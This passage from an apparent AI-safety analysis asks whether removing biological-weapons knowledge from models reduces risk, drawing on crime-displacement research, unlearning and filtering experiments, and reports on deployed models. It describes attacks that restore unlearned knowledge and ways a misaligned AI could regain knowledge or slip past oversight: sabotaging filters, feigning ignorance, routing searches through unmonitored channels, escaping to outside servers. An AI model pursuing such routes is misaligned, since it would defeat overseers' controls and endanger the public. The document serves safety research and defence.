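Enders and Sandler (2005), in *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, studied where terrorists attacked after 11 September 2001. They expected better security in rich countries to push terrorism into poor ones, but found no general shift. Attacks did move from Europe and Africa to the Middle East and Asia, especially attacks on Americans. The paper also explains that displacement sometimes fails to happen because attackers who value a target highly enough will attack it even when that becomes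 harder. A misaligned system that strongly preferred a biological attack could likewise keep pursuing one after some of its biological knowledge was removed.

### Guns and knives in Chicago

If attackers do switch weapons, the death toll depends on what they switch to. In *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?* (1968), Zimring used Chicago police records to study whether people who attacked with guns would have killed as often with knives, the most dangerous likely substitute.

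| Chicago, 1965–67 | Non-fatal attacks | Killings | Deaths per 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives | 16,127 | 391 | 2.4 |
| Firearms | 5,583 | 777 | 12.2 |

Gun attacks were about five times as likely to kill as knife attacks. If every gun attack had been a knife attack, with the same death rate as the other knife attacks, about 150 people would have died in them instead of 777.

That calculation assumes that people who use guns and people who use knives are equally intent on killing. The criminologist Marvin Wolfgang, who had studied homicide in Philadelphia, disagreed. He argued that few shooting deaths would be avoided if no gun were at hand, because the offender would kill with another weapon. On this view, guns appear deadlier than knives partly because people determined to kill choose them.

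Zimring replied that most killers in Chicago were not very determined. Police attributed 82% of the 1967 homicides to altercations over things like money, drink and domestic life, and noted in 54% of cases that the killer, the victim or both had been drinking. Only 30% of the people who died of gunshots had more than one wound, so most of the attackers had probably stopped with bullets left. Many of them seem to have wanted to hurt someone or win a fight, and whether the victim died depended on which weapon they used.

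Zimring also examined four weeks of assault reports in detail, using wound location as a sign of the attacker's intent. About 70% of knife attacks caused wounds to the head, neck, trunk or shoulders, against 56% of gun attacks, so the knife attackers seemed at least as serious as the gun attackers. To bias the comparison against his own conclusion, he then counted a knife attack as serious only if it left a puncture wound in a vital area, but counted every gun attack as serious, including those that missed. Gun attacks were still two and a half times as deadly as knife attacks.

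The dispute continued in Reason (1977), a libertarian magazine, which cited homicide studies from California and Pennsylvania as evidence that an enraged householder without a gun would be just as deadly with something else. It also mentioned a Cambridge University study that rejected Zimring's method. Wound location is only a rough guide to intention, since someone who has firmly decided to kill may choose a gun because one shot is enough.

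Later researchers avoided part of this problem by comparing guns with other guns. Anthony Braga and Philip Cook examined shootings in Boston from 2010 to 2014 and found that shootings with larger-calibre guns were much more likely to be fatal, although calibre had no clear relation to the number or location of the wounds. They estimated that there would have been about 40% fewer gun homicides if every attacker had used a small-calibre weapon. Attackers who choose larger-calibre guns could still differ in ways that police files don't record, but intention alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

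Zimring accepted that his argument didn't cover everyone, and wrote that gangland killers who couldn't get guns would turn to weapons "on the order of dynamite". He declined to predict how many lives the absence of guns would save, but called the probable effect quite substantial. Other criminologists later warned that a law against handguns alone might lead some attackers to use rifles and shotguns, which are deadlier. The effect of removing a weapon therefore depends on what people would use instead.

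### How often crime moves elsewhere

Terrorists are unusually committed. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made ordinary crimes harder to commit, for example by adding locks, lighting or cameras. They conclude that displacement is the exception rather than the rule. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* sets out their results by type:

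| What might change | Times researchers checked | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactic | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26% is the share of checks in which two reviewers found evidence "consistent with" displacement, not the share of prevented crimes that happened elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains that these percentages are only a general guide. Estimates of the size of the effect come from a smaller group of 13 studies, in which crime that moved to nearby places tended to be less than the crime that the project had prevented. The Center also warns that some displacement escapes notice, because offenders may move to another jurisdiction or take up a crime that victims rarely report.

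Diffusion looks as common as displacement mainly because of the figures for place. A police crackdown on one street often deters offenders on the next street too, and *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion*, a review of 44 studies of local policing, also found that benefits were more likely to spread than crime was to move. Removing a weapon from an AI system has no obvious equivalent of the next street. In the other four rows combined, researchers found displacement in 28% of checks and diffusion in 17%. A change of tactic, the closest parallel to route substitution, appeared in 11 of 49 checks.

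The Center says that whether offenders switch depends on their motivation, their existing skills, and the opportunities nearby. Career criminals and addicts tend to carry on, and may learn new skills to do so, while casual offenders tend to stop. When banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, and there was no sign that the thieves had taken up bank robbery, which is riskier and requires different skills.

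### What the records have in common

The crime studies support the claim that substitution is common but incomplete. The airport studies support it less well, because their figures are also consistent with terrorists replacing every hijacking with another kind of attack. The difference fits the Center's account, because a terrorist group with a political cause has more reason to look for another method than a shoplifter does.

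Across all the records, the share of the harm that remains is roughly the share of attacks that move to another method, multiplied by how deadly that method is compared with the first. If every gun attack in Chicago had become a knife attack, deaths from those attacks would still have fallen by about four-fifths. But if half the attackers in a group gave up and the rest took up a method three times as deadly, deaths would rise by 50%.

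The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody with them. It then turned to the nerve agent sarin, killing just over 20 people in two attacks in 1994 and 1995. Failing with biology didn't stop Aum from attacking, but sarin killed far fewer people than a contagious disease could have. This is only one case, and Aum never had a working biological weapon to lose.

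### A planner unlike these attackers

A capable AI system that seriously wanted power would have nearly everything the Center associates with switching. It would be highly motivated and would know about far more methods than any criminal does. Zimring left most weapons out of his comparison because people in a fight don't think of them, however easy they are to get. A system that could search through thousands of plans would overlook far fewer options.

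The Center points out that even determined offenders need time to learn a new crime, so there is less crime in the meantime. For a misaligned system running many copies, this delay might be short, because it could investigate several routes at once. It could also wait longer than most evaluations last, so an observer who saw no new attack in the first year might conclude that the system had given up when it was still preparing.

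Copies of one model would also vary less than criminals do. When a city makes burglary harder, only some burglars stop, because they differ in skill and commitment. A thousand copies have the same weights, so if one concludes that a cyberattack is the next best plan, most of the others probably will too. Substitution might therefore be close to all or nothing, and the 26% from the crime studies is little help in predicting which.

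Developers also shouldn't count on diffusion, in which measures against some crimes also reduce others they didn't target. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, write that this happens because offenders are unsure how far the extra risk extends and misjudge what they would gain from other crimes. A well-informed planner would make fewer such mistakes, unless it didn't know what it had lost.

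Thinking faster wouldn't automatically give the system access to a power grid or an army of robots, and it might find no other route good enough to try. Still, the cautious assumption is full substitution, as in the route model's first example, where removal saved lives only because the other routes were less deadly.

Whether the Chicago result applies to an AI system depends on why the system would kill. A system that seeks power and has no interest in killing resembles Zimring's barroom fighter more than his gangland assassin. It would stop once it had won, and the number of deaths would depend largely on its method. A system that could win only by killing most of the population is closer to the assassin. Without a pathogen, it would look for an equally destructive method, and removing weapons knowledge would save lives only if it couldn't find or use one.

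A determined system could also try to make up for a weaker weapon by attacking repeatedly. A person with a knife would need about five attacks to cause as many deaths, on average, as one attack with a gun. One successful release of a contagious pathogen could start a pandemic that killed 500 million people, and a system whose other attacks each killed a million would need 500 of them to match it. Many copies of the system might be able to plan that many attacks, but people would begin to respond after the first.

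## Experiments on removing the knowledge and on regaining it

After a developer tries to remove knowledge from an AI system, both the developer and the system may be unable to tell what the system has lost. Knowledge that no longer appears in a model's answers can still be in its weights, and knowledge that has left the weights can return. Removal saves no lives if either happens easily.

Since 2024, researchers have tried first to erase this knowledge from finished models and later to keep it out of training data.

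### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

In March 2024, the Center for AI Safety released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which gave researchers a common measure of hazardous knowledge in AI models. It contained 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous facts, so that publishing them wouldn't help an attacker much. To check that they were a good proxy for the dangerous knowledge, the Center held back 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

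The unlearning method associated with the benchmark is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). It works on a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it reads. A developer collects hazardous text, such as virology papers, and harmless text, such as Wikipedia articles, and chooses a fixed vector of noise. Further training then changes some of the model's lower layers. On hazardous text, it pushes the activations towards the noise. On harmless text, it holds them close to what they were in the original model. The training minimises this quantity:

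**average over hazardous text of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over harmless text of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²**

Here M(t) is the changed model's activation at word t, M₀(t) is the original model's, u is the noise vector, and c sets the strength of the noise. A larger α protects harmless knowledge more and removes hazardous knowledge less.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes RMU as very sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, noise distorts the model's activations for the rest of the prompt, and the model writes gibberish. RMU cut the biology score of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Zephyr's score on MMLU, a general test of 57 subjects, fell by only one percentage point.

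Early checks suggested that this kind of unlearning was hard to undo. In one version of its paper, the Center for AI Safety tested a similar method called CUT, which pushes a model's activations from those of an expert towards those of a novice. Simple classifiers that predicted the right answers from the activations did only slightly better than chance. On sample questions, an automated search jailbroke the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

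### Attacks that bring the answers back

Łucki and colleagues then compared RMU with ordinary refusal training and with another unlearning method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model away from the hazardous answers. They adapted each attack to the defence it faced. The table gives the models' scores on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%:

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
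|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Cancelling certain directions in the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding an optimised string before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

When researchers deleted only 0.9% of the weights in a model treated with RMU, its biology score rose by 24 points. Deleting weights can't teach a model biology, so the knowledge must still have been there. The ten fine-tuning examples couldn't have taught the model the tested facts either, because they contained none of them. RMU had made the knowledge only somewhat harder to access, much as refusal training does, and it was less resistant than refusal training to all four attacks.

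NPO did better, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it, but it also lowered the model's general score more, from 58.1% to 52.1%. Some of the points it regained may not reflect knowledge of biology. Other researchers later found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, so a score in the forties is weak evidence of hazardous knowledge.

A misaligned system couldn't normally delete its own weights or edit its own activations. The fine-tuning result is more worrying, because developers often train a model further after its safety work. If ten harmless examples can restore the knowledge, a developer might restore it by accident, without any effort by the system.

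### Retraining on some facts to recover others

If a model answers virology questions after researchers retrain it on virology, the retraining may have uncovered old knowledge or taught the model that knowledge again. Deeb and Roger designed their relearning test to distinguish between these two possibilities.

They first define removal strictly. For a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949, unlearning has removed the answer only if the weights after unlearning would be the same whichever year was true. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

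Nobody can directly measure whether a large model still holds knowledge after unlearning, so researchers test for it indirectly. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, make the model unlearn all of them, and split them into two groups. They then retrain the model on one group, 628 facts in most runs, and test it on the other 157. If the model recovers the second group, it must still have held those facts, because the first group contains no clues to them.

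Most of the experiments used Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, and three methods: RMU, training the model to predict the unwanted text badly, and training it on wrong answers. The facts came from dated events of the twentieth century, school and university subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The measure was the recovery rate:

**accuracy of the unlearned model on the untaught facts after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining**

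For facts the model had learned in its main training, every method gave a recovery rate of at least 88%. This rate slightly overstates the attack's success because it includes correct guesses. For example, if the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one recovers to 53%, the recovery rate is 88%. Guessing alone scores 25%, so even perfect removal would give a recovery rate of 42%. Measured above guessing, the model in this example has kept 80% of the knowledge.

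The weakness remained even when the removal was strong enough to damage harmless knowledge. Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back the facts about dates.

The results differed for their fourth set of facts, which were invented names and birthdays that they fine-tuned the model on before unlearning. They first reported that retraining also recovered these facts, but a reviewer found that the set listed some names twice with different birthdays. When they corrected the set and reran the experiment, recovery rates were below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods but stayed high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so the two methods had left little for retraining to recover.

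The corrected result shows that the test doesn't always find hidden knowledge, which makes its other findings more believable. It also suggests that facts learned in a short, late stage of training are easier to remove than facts learned in the main training. Since models learn virology mostly in the main training, experiments that teach a model invented facts and then erase them probably make unlearning look more effective than it is.

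The test can miss some hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, recovering one fact would not help recover the others. However, they did test a hard case, storing birthdays in one half of the layers and suppressing them with the other half, while leaving other birthdays alone. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

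### Leaving the documents out

Data filtering avoids the problem of finding knowledge inside a trained network. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran the fullest public test for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with different amounts of biology text removed.

The filter has two stages. The first checks every document against a list of terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 biology papers. Most documents contain fewer than two of the terms and pass. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, selects which of the rest to drop. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. The stronger version skips the classifier and drops every document the list catches, which removed 8.42% of documents from the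 main training stage and 9.36% from a shorter final stage.

The filtered models lost most of the measured knowledge. They scored no better than chance when judging each answer without seeing the alternatives. On multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking, a strong post-training defence that scrambles a model's activations when it reads hazardous text. The researchers saw no loss on unrelated subjects.

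The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning them on biology papers. This training ran for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had resisted. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the filtered models' biology knowledge, so filtering protects against the accidental recovery that unlearning allows.

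O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very much. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, and they cite the cost of WMDP as a sign of how much expert work such text requires. That difficulty would hinder a small group of terrorists more than a capable AI system, which could read and sort papers itself. The papers used in the attack came from the published literature.

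Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of knowledge. Other researchers have filtered toxic text out of training and found the resulting models sometimes easier to turn to bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can arise from almost anything. If they are right, a developer could filter out much of virology but not persuasion, which a system can learn from any novel or sales pitch. That would fit Roger's view that virology is harder to rediscover than persuasion strategies. It would also mean that a misaligned system could still seek power through routes such as persuasion.

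### Teaching false facts

Roger had hoped that false information might work where erasure failed, because a model that can't tell true facts from false ones is nearly as limited as a model with neither. Both direct tests of this idea have been disappointing. Training on wrong answers was one of the methods that Deeb and Roger defeated with their attack, and even before the attack it lowered accuracy less than the other methods did.

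O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed the altered papers into the last stage of training. The models relearned slightly more slowly when attacked. But the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions, perhaps because the models learned the field's vocabulary from them and could guess more easily. An earlier proof of concept at Anthropic had changed a model's beliefs this way, so the researchers blame their documents, which contradicted one another, more than the idea. For now, plans that depend on a misaligned system believing false virology have little experimental support.

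### Reserved weights and hidden words

Filtering depends on labels, which are often wrong. An otherwise harmless document may contain a dangerous paragraph, or the filter may miss a dangerous document. Two later methods are meant to handle these errors.

Shilov's method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text labelled as hazardous, the method computes a change for every weight but applies the changes only to the reserved ones. When the model trains on text labelled as harmless, the method switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text without a clear label trains the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

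The method is worth using mainly because of how it handles unlabelled text. In a test with English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text still mostly changed the reserved weights, because the network had already begun to store Spanish there. In models of 8 million to 64 million weights, less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models got larger.

Shilov then removed biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Training took 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. To match an ordinary model's knowledge of biology, this model needed 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million for a model treated with RMU. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million. Leaving out medicine, chemistry and earth science as well raised this to 92 million, the same as the new method, but did more harm to the model's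 knowledge of neighbouring subjects. All of these models eventually regained the biology.

The complete model contains the hazardous knowledge until the developer deletes the reserved weights, a drawback that matters more for misalignment than for misuse. A misaligned system could act before the deletion if the developer tests or uses that version, or it could try to obtain a copy kept for approved researchers.

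Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter training data at the level of individual words. A model can learn a good deal from fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A filter that drops whole documents must either miss such fragments or throw away the text around them.

Their classifier therefore labels each token. In one version of the method, the model reads the unwanted tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. The other version also replaces them with a blank marker, so the model never sees them. The researchers tested the method on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology.

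The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, a 7,000-fold slowdown. Filtering whole documents instead gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. The filtered model also did about as badly as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and its open-ended answers to health questions were a tenth as likely to be correct. It withstood fine-tuning about ten times better than a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

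The exam results are better evidence that the knowledge was missing than the figure of 7,000, because that figure measures how well a model predicts medical text, which the method stops it from learning. Rathi and Radford also cite a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues, which filtered whole documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as evidence that filtering suppresses such knowledge.

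### The cost in useful knowledge

People also need virology to make vaccines and track outbreaks, and the early methods couldn't separate those uses from weapons work. CUT left college biology largely intact, but the Center for AI Safety found that it removed introductory virology along with the hazardous material. The Center didn't try to unlearn chemistry because it wasn't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. This fits the earlier comparison of death tolls, which gave developers more reason to start with pathogens than with poisons.

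Filtering seems to do less damage to useful knowledge, but researchers have measured that damage only in part. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of their test of wanted biology because those subjects overlap too much with the hazardous questions. They found no damage in history, physics and common sense, but they did not test how useful the model remains to a virologist. Shilov notes that when their classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, 56% of the documents it flags are harmless.

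Rathi and Radford filtered training data by labelling single words instead of whole documents. In models of 521 million weights, this removed as much medical knowledge as document filtering did, with less harm to knowledge of biology. They also tested the worry that a model must know about a subject to refuse questions on it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one.

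A developer who wants to serve virologists could keep a full model for approved users, as the Center proposed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest instead giving everyone the filtered model and letting approved users' sessions also search a separate database of sensitive knowledge. This seems safer against a misaligned system, because a full model has the knowledge available during every task, whereas the developer can disconnect the database and log each request to it.

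### Supplying the missing text

That alternative works because a filtered model lacks the facts but keeps the general ability to understand a scientific passage. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, which experts could answer unaided but other people could answer only with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

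Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. But fine-tuning the models on biology and also supplying the abstract defeated every combination of defences.

The researchers find this somewhat reassuring, because if a model can find hazardous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool, so the model adds little to what a terrorist could do alone. This reasoning holds for misuse but doesn't help against a misaligned system, which would do the searching itself. The experiment suggests that a page of text is enough for such a system to get simple facts.

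Finding an answer on a page that contains it is an easy case. To make a weapon, a system would have to find many sources, notice which were wrong, and combine them with practical details that scientists often leave out of papers. The experiments did not test these models on anything like that.

### The model as its own adversary

In nearly all these experiments a person attacks the model. In the severity argument the attacker is the model, or copies of it, and it has at least four ways to regain what it lost. The experiments cover them very unevenly:

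| Way to regain the knowledge | Tested by | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Look it up | O'Brien and colleagues, who supplied the text | Filtered models used it well |
| Ask another model | None of them | – |
| Train a copy or a successor | All five attack studies, with people doing the training | Fast after unlearning, much slower after filtering |
| Reason from science it still knows | None directly | – |

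Asking another model may be the easiest of the four ways to regain the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues write that open-weight models tend to lag only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. A filtered system with internet access could download an open-weight model whose developer removed nothing, and ask it. Removal by one developer therefore protects less if others release capable models with the knowledge intact, though no experiment here measured how much less.

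To regain the knowledge through training, a system treated with RMU would need little more than ten harmless examples, while a filtered system would need papers, processors, time and access to its own weights. The filtered system might instead wait for a successor that has the knowledge. AI systems already help to build the filters. In *Deep Ignorance*, a language model wrote the list of terms and labelled some of the classifier's examples. A misaligned model with that job could leave gaps in the filter, and the next model would then learn the knowledge that was meant to be removed. People could check for this by testing the new model's knowledge, provided that it didn't pretend to be ignorant. Roger thinks his retraining test should be fairly robust to such pretence, because it trains the model to answer before measuring what it knows.

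Reasoning is the least understood way for a model to regain removed knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* raises the risk that a model could rebuild a dangerous ability from harmless knowledge, but the experiments don't show how likely this is. Deeb and Roger deliberately chose facts that nobody could work out by reasoning, and dropped questions that depended on skill. In the WMDP test, the model answers questions without a long investigation first.

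Rathi and Radford's study hints that knowing a neighbouring science isn't enough to reconstruct removed knowledge. Their filtered model kept its knowledge of biology but did no better than guessing on medical exams. However, a model of that size reasons poorly about any subject. A fairer test would give a strong filtered model weeks of computing time and general scientific sources, then count how many of the missing facts it could reconstruct. Roger concedes that the most powerful systems would succeed, but there is more hope that filtering would work on systems not far above human ability.

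### Delay and detection

A filtered model may be able to regain the knowledge, but it has to search, download or train to do so, and each of these can leave a record that people can see. A model that already has virology in its weights can plan an attack without taking any of these steps.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system needs 200 separate searches to learn what it lacks, and that monitoring has a 1% chance of catching each search, independently of the others. The chance that the system finishes unnoticed is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If it needs only 20 searches, the chance is about 82%. Removing more background knowledge therefore makes even weak monitoring more useful, because the system has more to find.

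The searches wouldn't really be independent. A system that found one unmonitored channel could make all 200 searches there, and a system assigned to biology work could hide its questions among legitimate ones. Once a system escaped to its own computers, as in Shulman's scenario, nobody would be logging its searches.

This helps interpret the fraction in the route model, which is the share of would-be biological attempts in which removal holds. For the unlearning methods of 2024, the fraction is probably close to zero wherever a system goes through any further training. For filtering, it depends mostly on how often an attempt begins and ends while the developer still controls what the system can read, and on how quickly people respond to a warning. The most favourable case is an attempt that people stop within days. If an attempt lasts for months on stolen servers, removal makes little difference.

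Developers can improve these odds without any advance in unlearning. They could filter the training data, keep biology papers from systems that don't need them, and treat a search for the missing material as a warning sign. If a system has unrestricted internet access, removal alone would mostly delay it in regaining the knowledge, perhaps only briefly.

### Knowledge and laboratory work

An AI system with all the relevant knowledge would still need someone or something to do the physical work. In a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with language models from mid-2025 did no better than novices with only the internet, and few in either group completed the main tasks.

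The trial suggests that instructions weren't the main obstacle. Laboratory work takes practice, and a novice can fail at a step that the instructions describe correctly. If the same is true of the people or machines that a misaligned system relies on, its biological route is less likely to work than one would expect from its knowledge, and removing that knowledge saves fewer lives than estimated with the route model.

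This result deserves limited weight. Only about nine of the 153 novices completed the tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may be more effective for teaching novices. A misaligned system could also hire or deceive trained scientists instead of novices.

The trial also measured only what a language model adds to the internet, since both groups could look things up. No participant had to work without the knowledge altogether, so the trial didn't test the effect of removing it. People with good instructions often fail, but this doesn't show that people without them would do nearly as well.

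### From small models to frontier systems

The models in the filtering experiments had between 8 million and 6.9 billion weights. Leading developers seldom publish the size of their systems, but DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is nearly 100 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance* and 27 times as much training text. O'Brien and colleagues also say that their models can't compete with others of the same size, and the models weren't trained to hold a conversation, use tools or work through a long problem.

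Two findings suggest that removal might work better at larger scale. Shilov found that less knowledge leaked as models grew, and Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown increased with size. But Shilov also warns that the documents a filter misses do more harm in larger models. Larger models are also better at using whatever they find later.

A filtered model can also learn much of the filtered subject despite a large slowdown. Suppose a developer trains a filtered model with 100,000 times the compute of Rathi and Radford's largest. If the slowdown stayed at 7,000-fold, the model would predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model with about 14 times the compute of their largest, and so would know more medicine than their largest unfiltered model. The slowdown would probably be greater at that size, but nobody has measured it. A developer deciding whether a frontier system lacks mass-casualty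 knowledge needs evidence from attacks on that system, including attempts to let it recover the knowledge through search and reasoning.

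## What deployed AI systems know and do

The AI systems that leading developers now sell contain a good deal of knowledge about biological and chemical weapons. In 2026, some of them also broke into computers without authorisation. Those break-ins used no biology or chemistry, so removing weapons knowledge would not have prevented them.

### Weapons knowledge in leading models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests each major model for weapons knowledge and publishes the results in a document called a system card. It uses two thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can substitute for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing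 new chemical or biological weapons that could do such damage.

In its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It acknowledges that the first judgement is hard to make with full confidence and the second was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July. It repeated them in September in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and then in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

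Mythos 5 scored 56% on a test of practical virology questions with images, on which human experts averaged 22%. Anthropic considers a planning exercise its strongest sign of CB-2 capabilities. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalists' teams beat all three specialists' teams, which suggests that the model made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge. But with only six teams, a random ranking would have put generalists in the top two places one time in five.

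Other tests found serious weaknesses in the model. Five teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper, and every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas, tended to choose complicated designs over simple ones, and sometimes carried out a request even after identifying a flaw in it. Anthropic could not check whether any of the biological designs would work.

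These tests measure what people can do with a model's help, while the severity argument concerns what a model could do for its own ends. Anthropic found that the model gave more useful help to people with more expertise, partly because they could correct its mistakes. A misaligned system acting alone might therefore do worse than the teams did, and its poor judgement could limit it as much as missing knowledge would. Poor judgement is unlikely to protect people for long, because developers want models to have better judgement for ordinary work too.

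Much of this evidence comes from the company that sells the models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, urges Anthropic to work with third parties on new CB-2 tests and to commission independent risk assessments.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a threshold called High capability that is similar to CB-1. In July 2025 it began treating ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

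### Which developers remove the knowledge

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, separates safeguards that change what a model knows from those that govern what it does or who can use it. Data filtering and unlearning belong to the first kind. Refusal training, monitoring and access controls belong to the second kind, which leaves the knowledge in the model.

According to the Forum's survey of safeguards against biological misuse, data filtering and unlearning are each mentioned in the safety frameworks of some but not all of its members. The Forum marks unlearning as experimental and lists teaching models false information only as a proposed or experimental technique.

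OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It reused filters it had built for GPT-4o, a closed model, so it has also done some filtering for its commercial systems. Its researchers then trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and let it browse the web. The model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its High capability threshold. This is encouraging, but the two models differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap was due to filtering.

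A developer has a strong reason to filter weapons knowledge out of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's monitoring. The same reasoning applies to a closed model that might copy itself to computers outside its developer's control.

In describing how it cleaned the training data for Mythos 5, Anthropic lists several general methods, such as removing duplicates, but doesn't mention biology. Whatever the filters removed, the model still scored far above human experts on the virology test. The 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers filtered out documents about weapons therefore isn't evidence that the company's commercial models lack the knowledge.

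Developers sometimes limit a commercial model's dangerous abilities by leaving some tasks out of its training. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and that the model is weaker than Mythos 5 at combining many software vulnerabilities into one attack. He doubts this approach will work for long. Anthropic didn't show the same restraint with virology, where he finds Opus 5 marginally better than Mythos 5.

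### Safeguards that leave the knowledge in place

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so both contain the same knowledge of virology. They differ in their classifiers, which are programs that look for restricted subjects in a conversation. When someone using Fable 5 through Anthropic's own apps asks about restricted biology, the classifiers pass the request to an older model. Vetted users can get Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions.

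A developer can loosen a safeguard of this kind without retraining the model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, because the classifiers were stopping too much harmless work. It continued to block virology and toxicology requests.

Classifiers can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers were off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges, on platforms where contractors help train its models. A Russian news report, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), attributes this to a setting meant only for Anthropic's employees, which turned off both blocking and record-keeping. About 50,000 vetted contractors used the platforms between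 May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic later had another model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197, including 757 from the company's own teams. Anthropic found no clear malicious use. If the models had lacked bioweapons knowledge, there would have been less for anyone to extract during those months.

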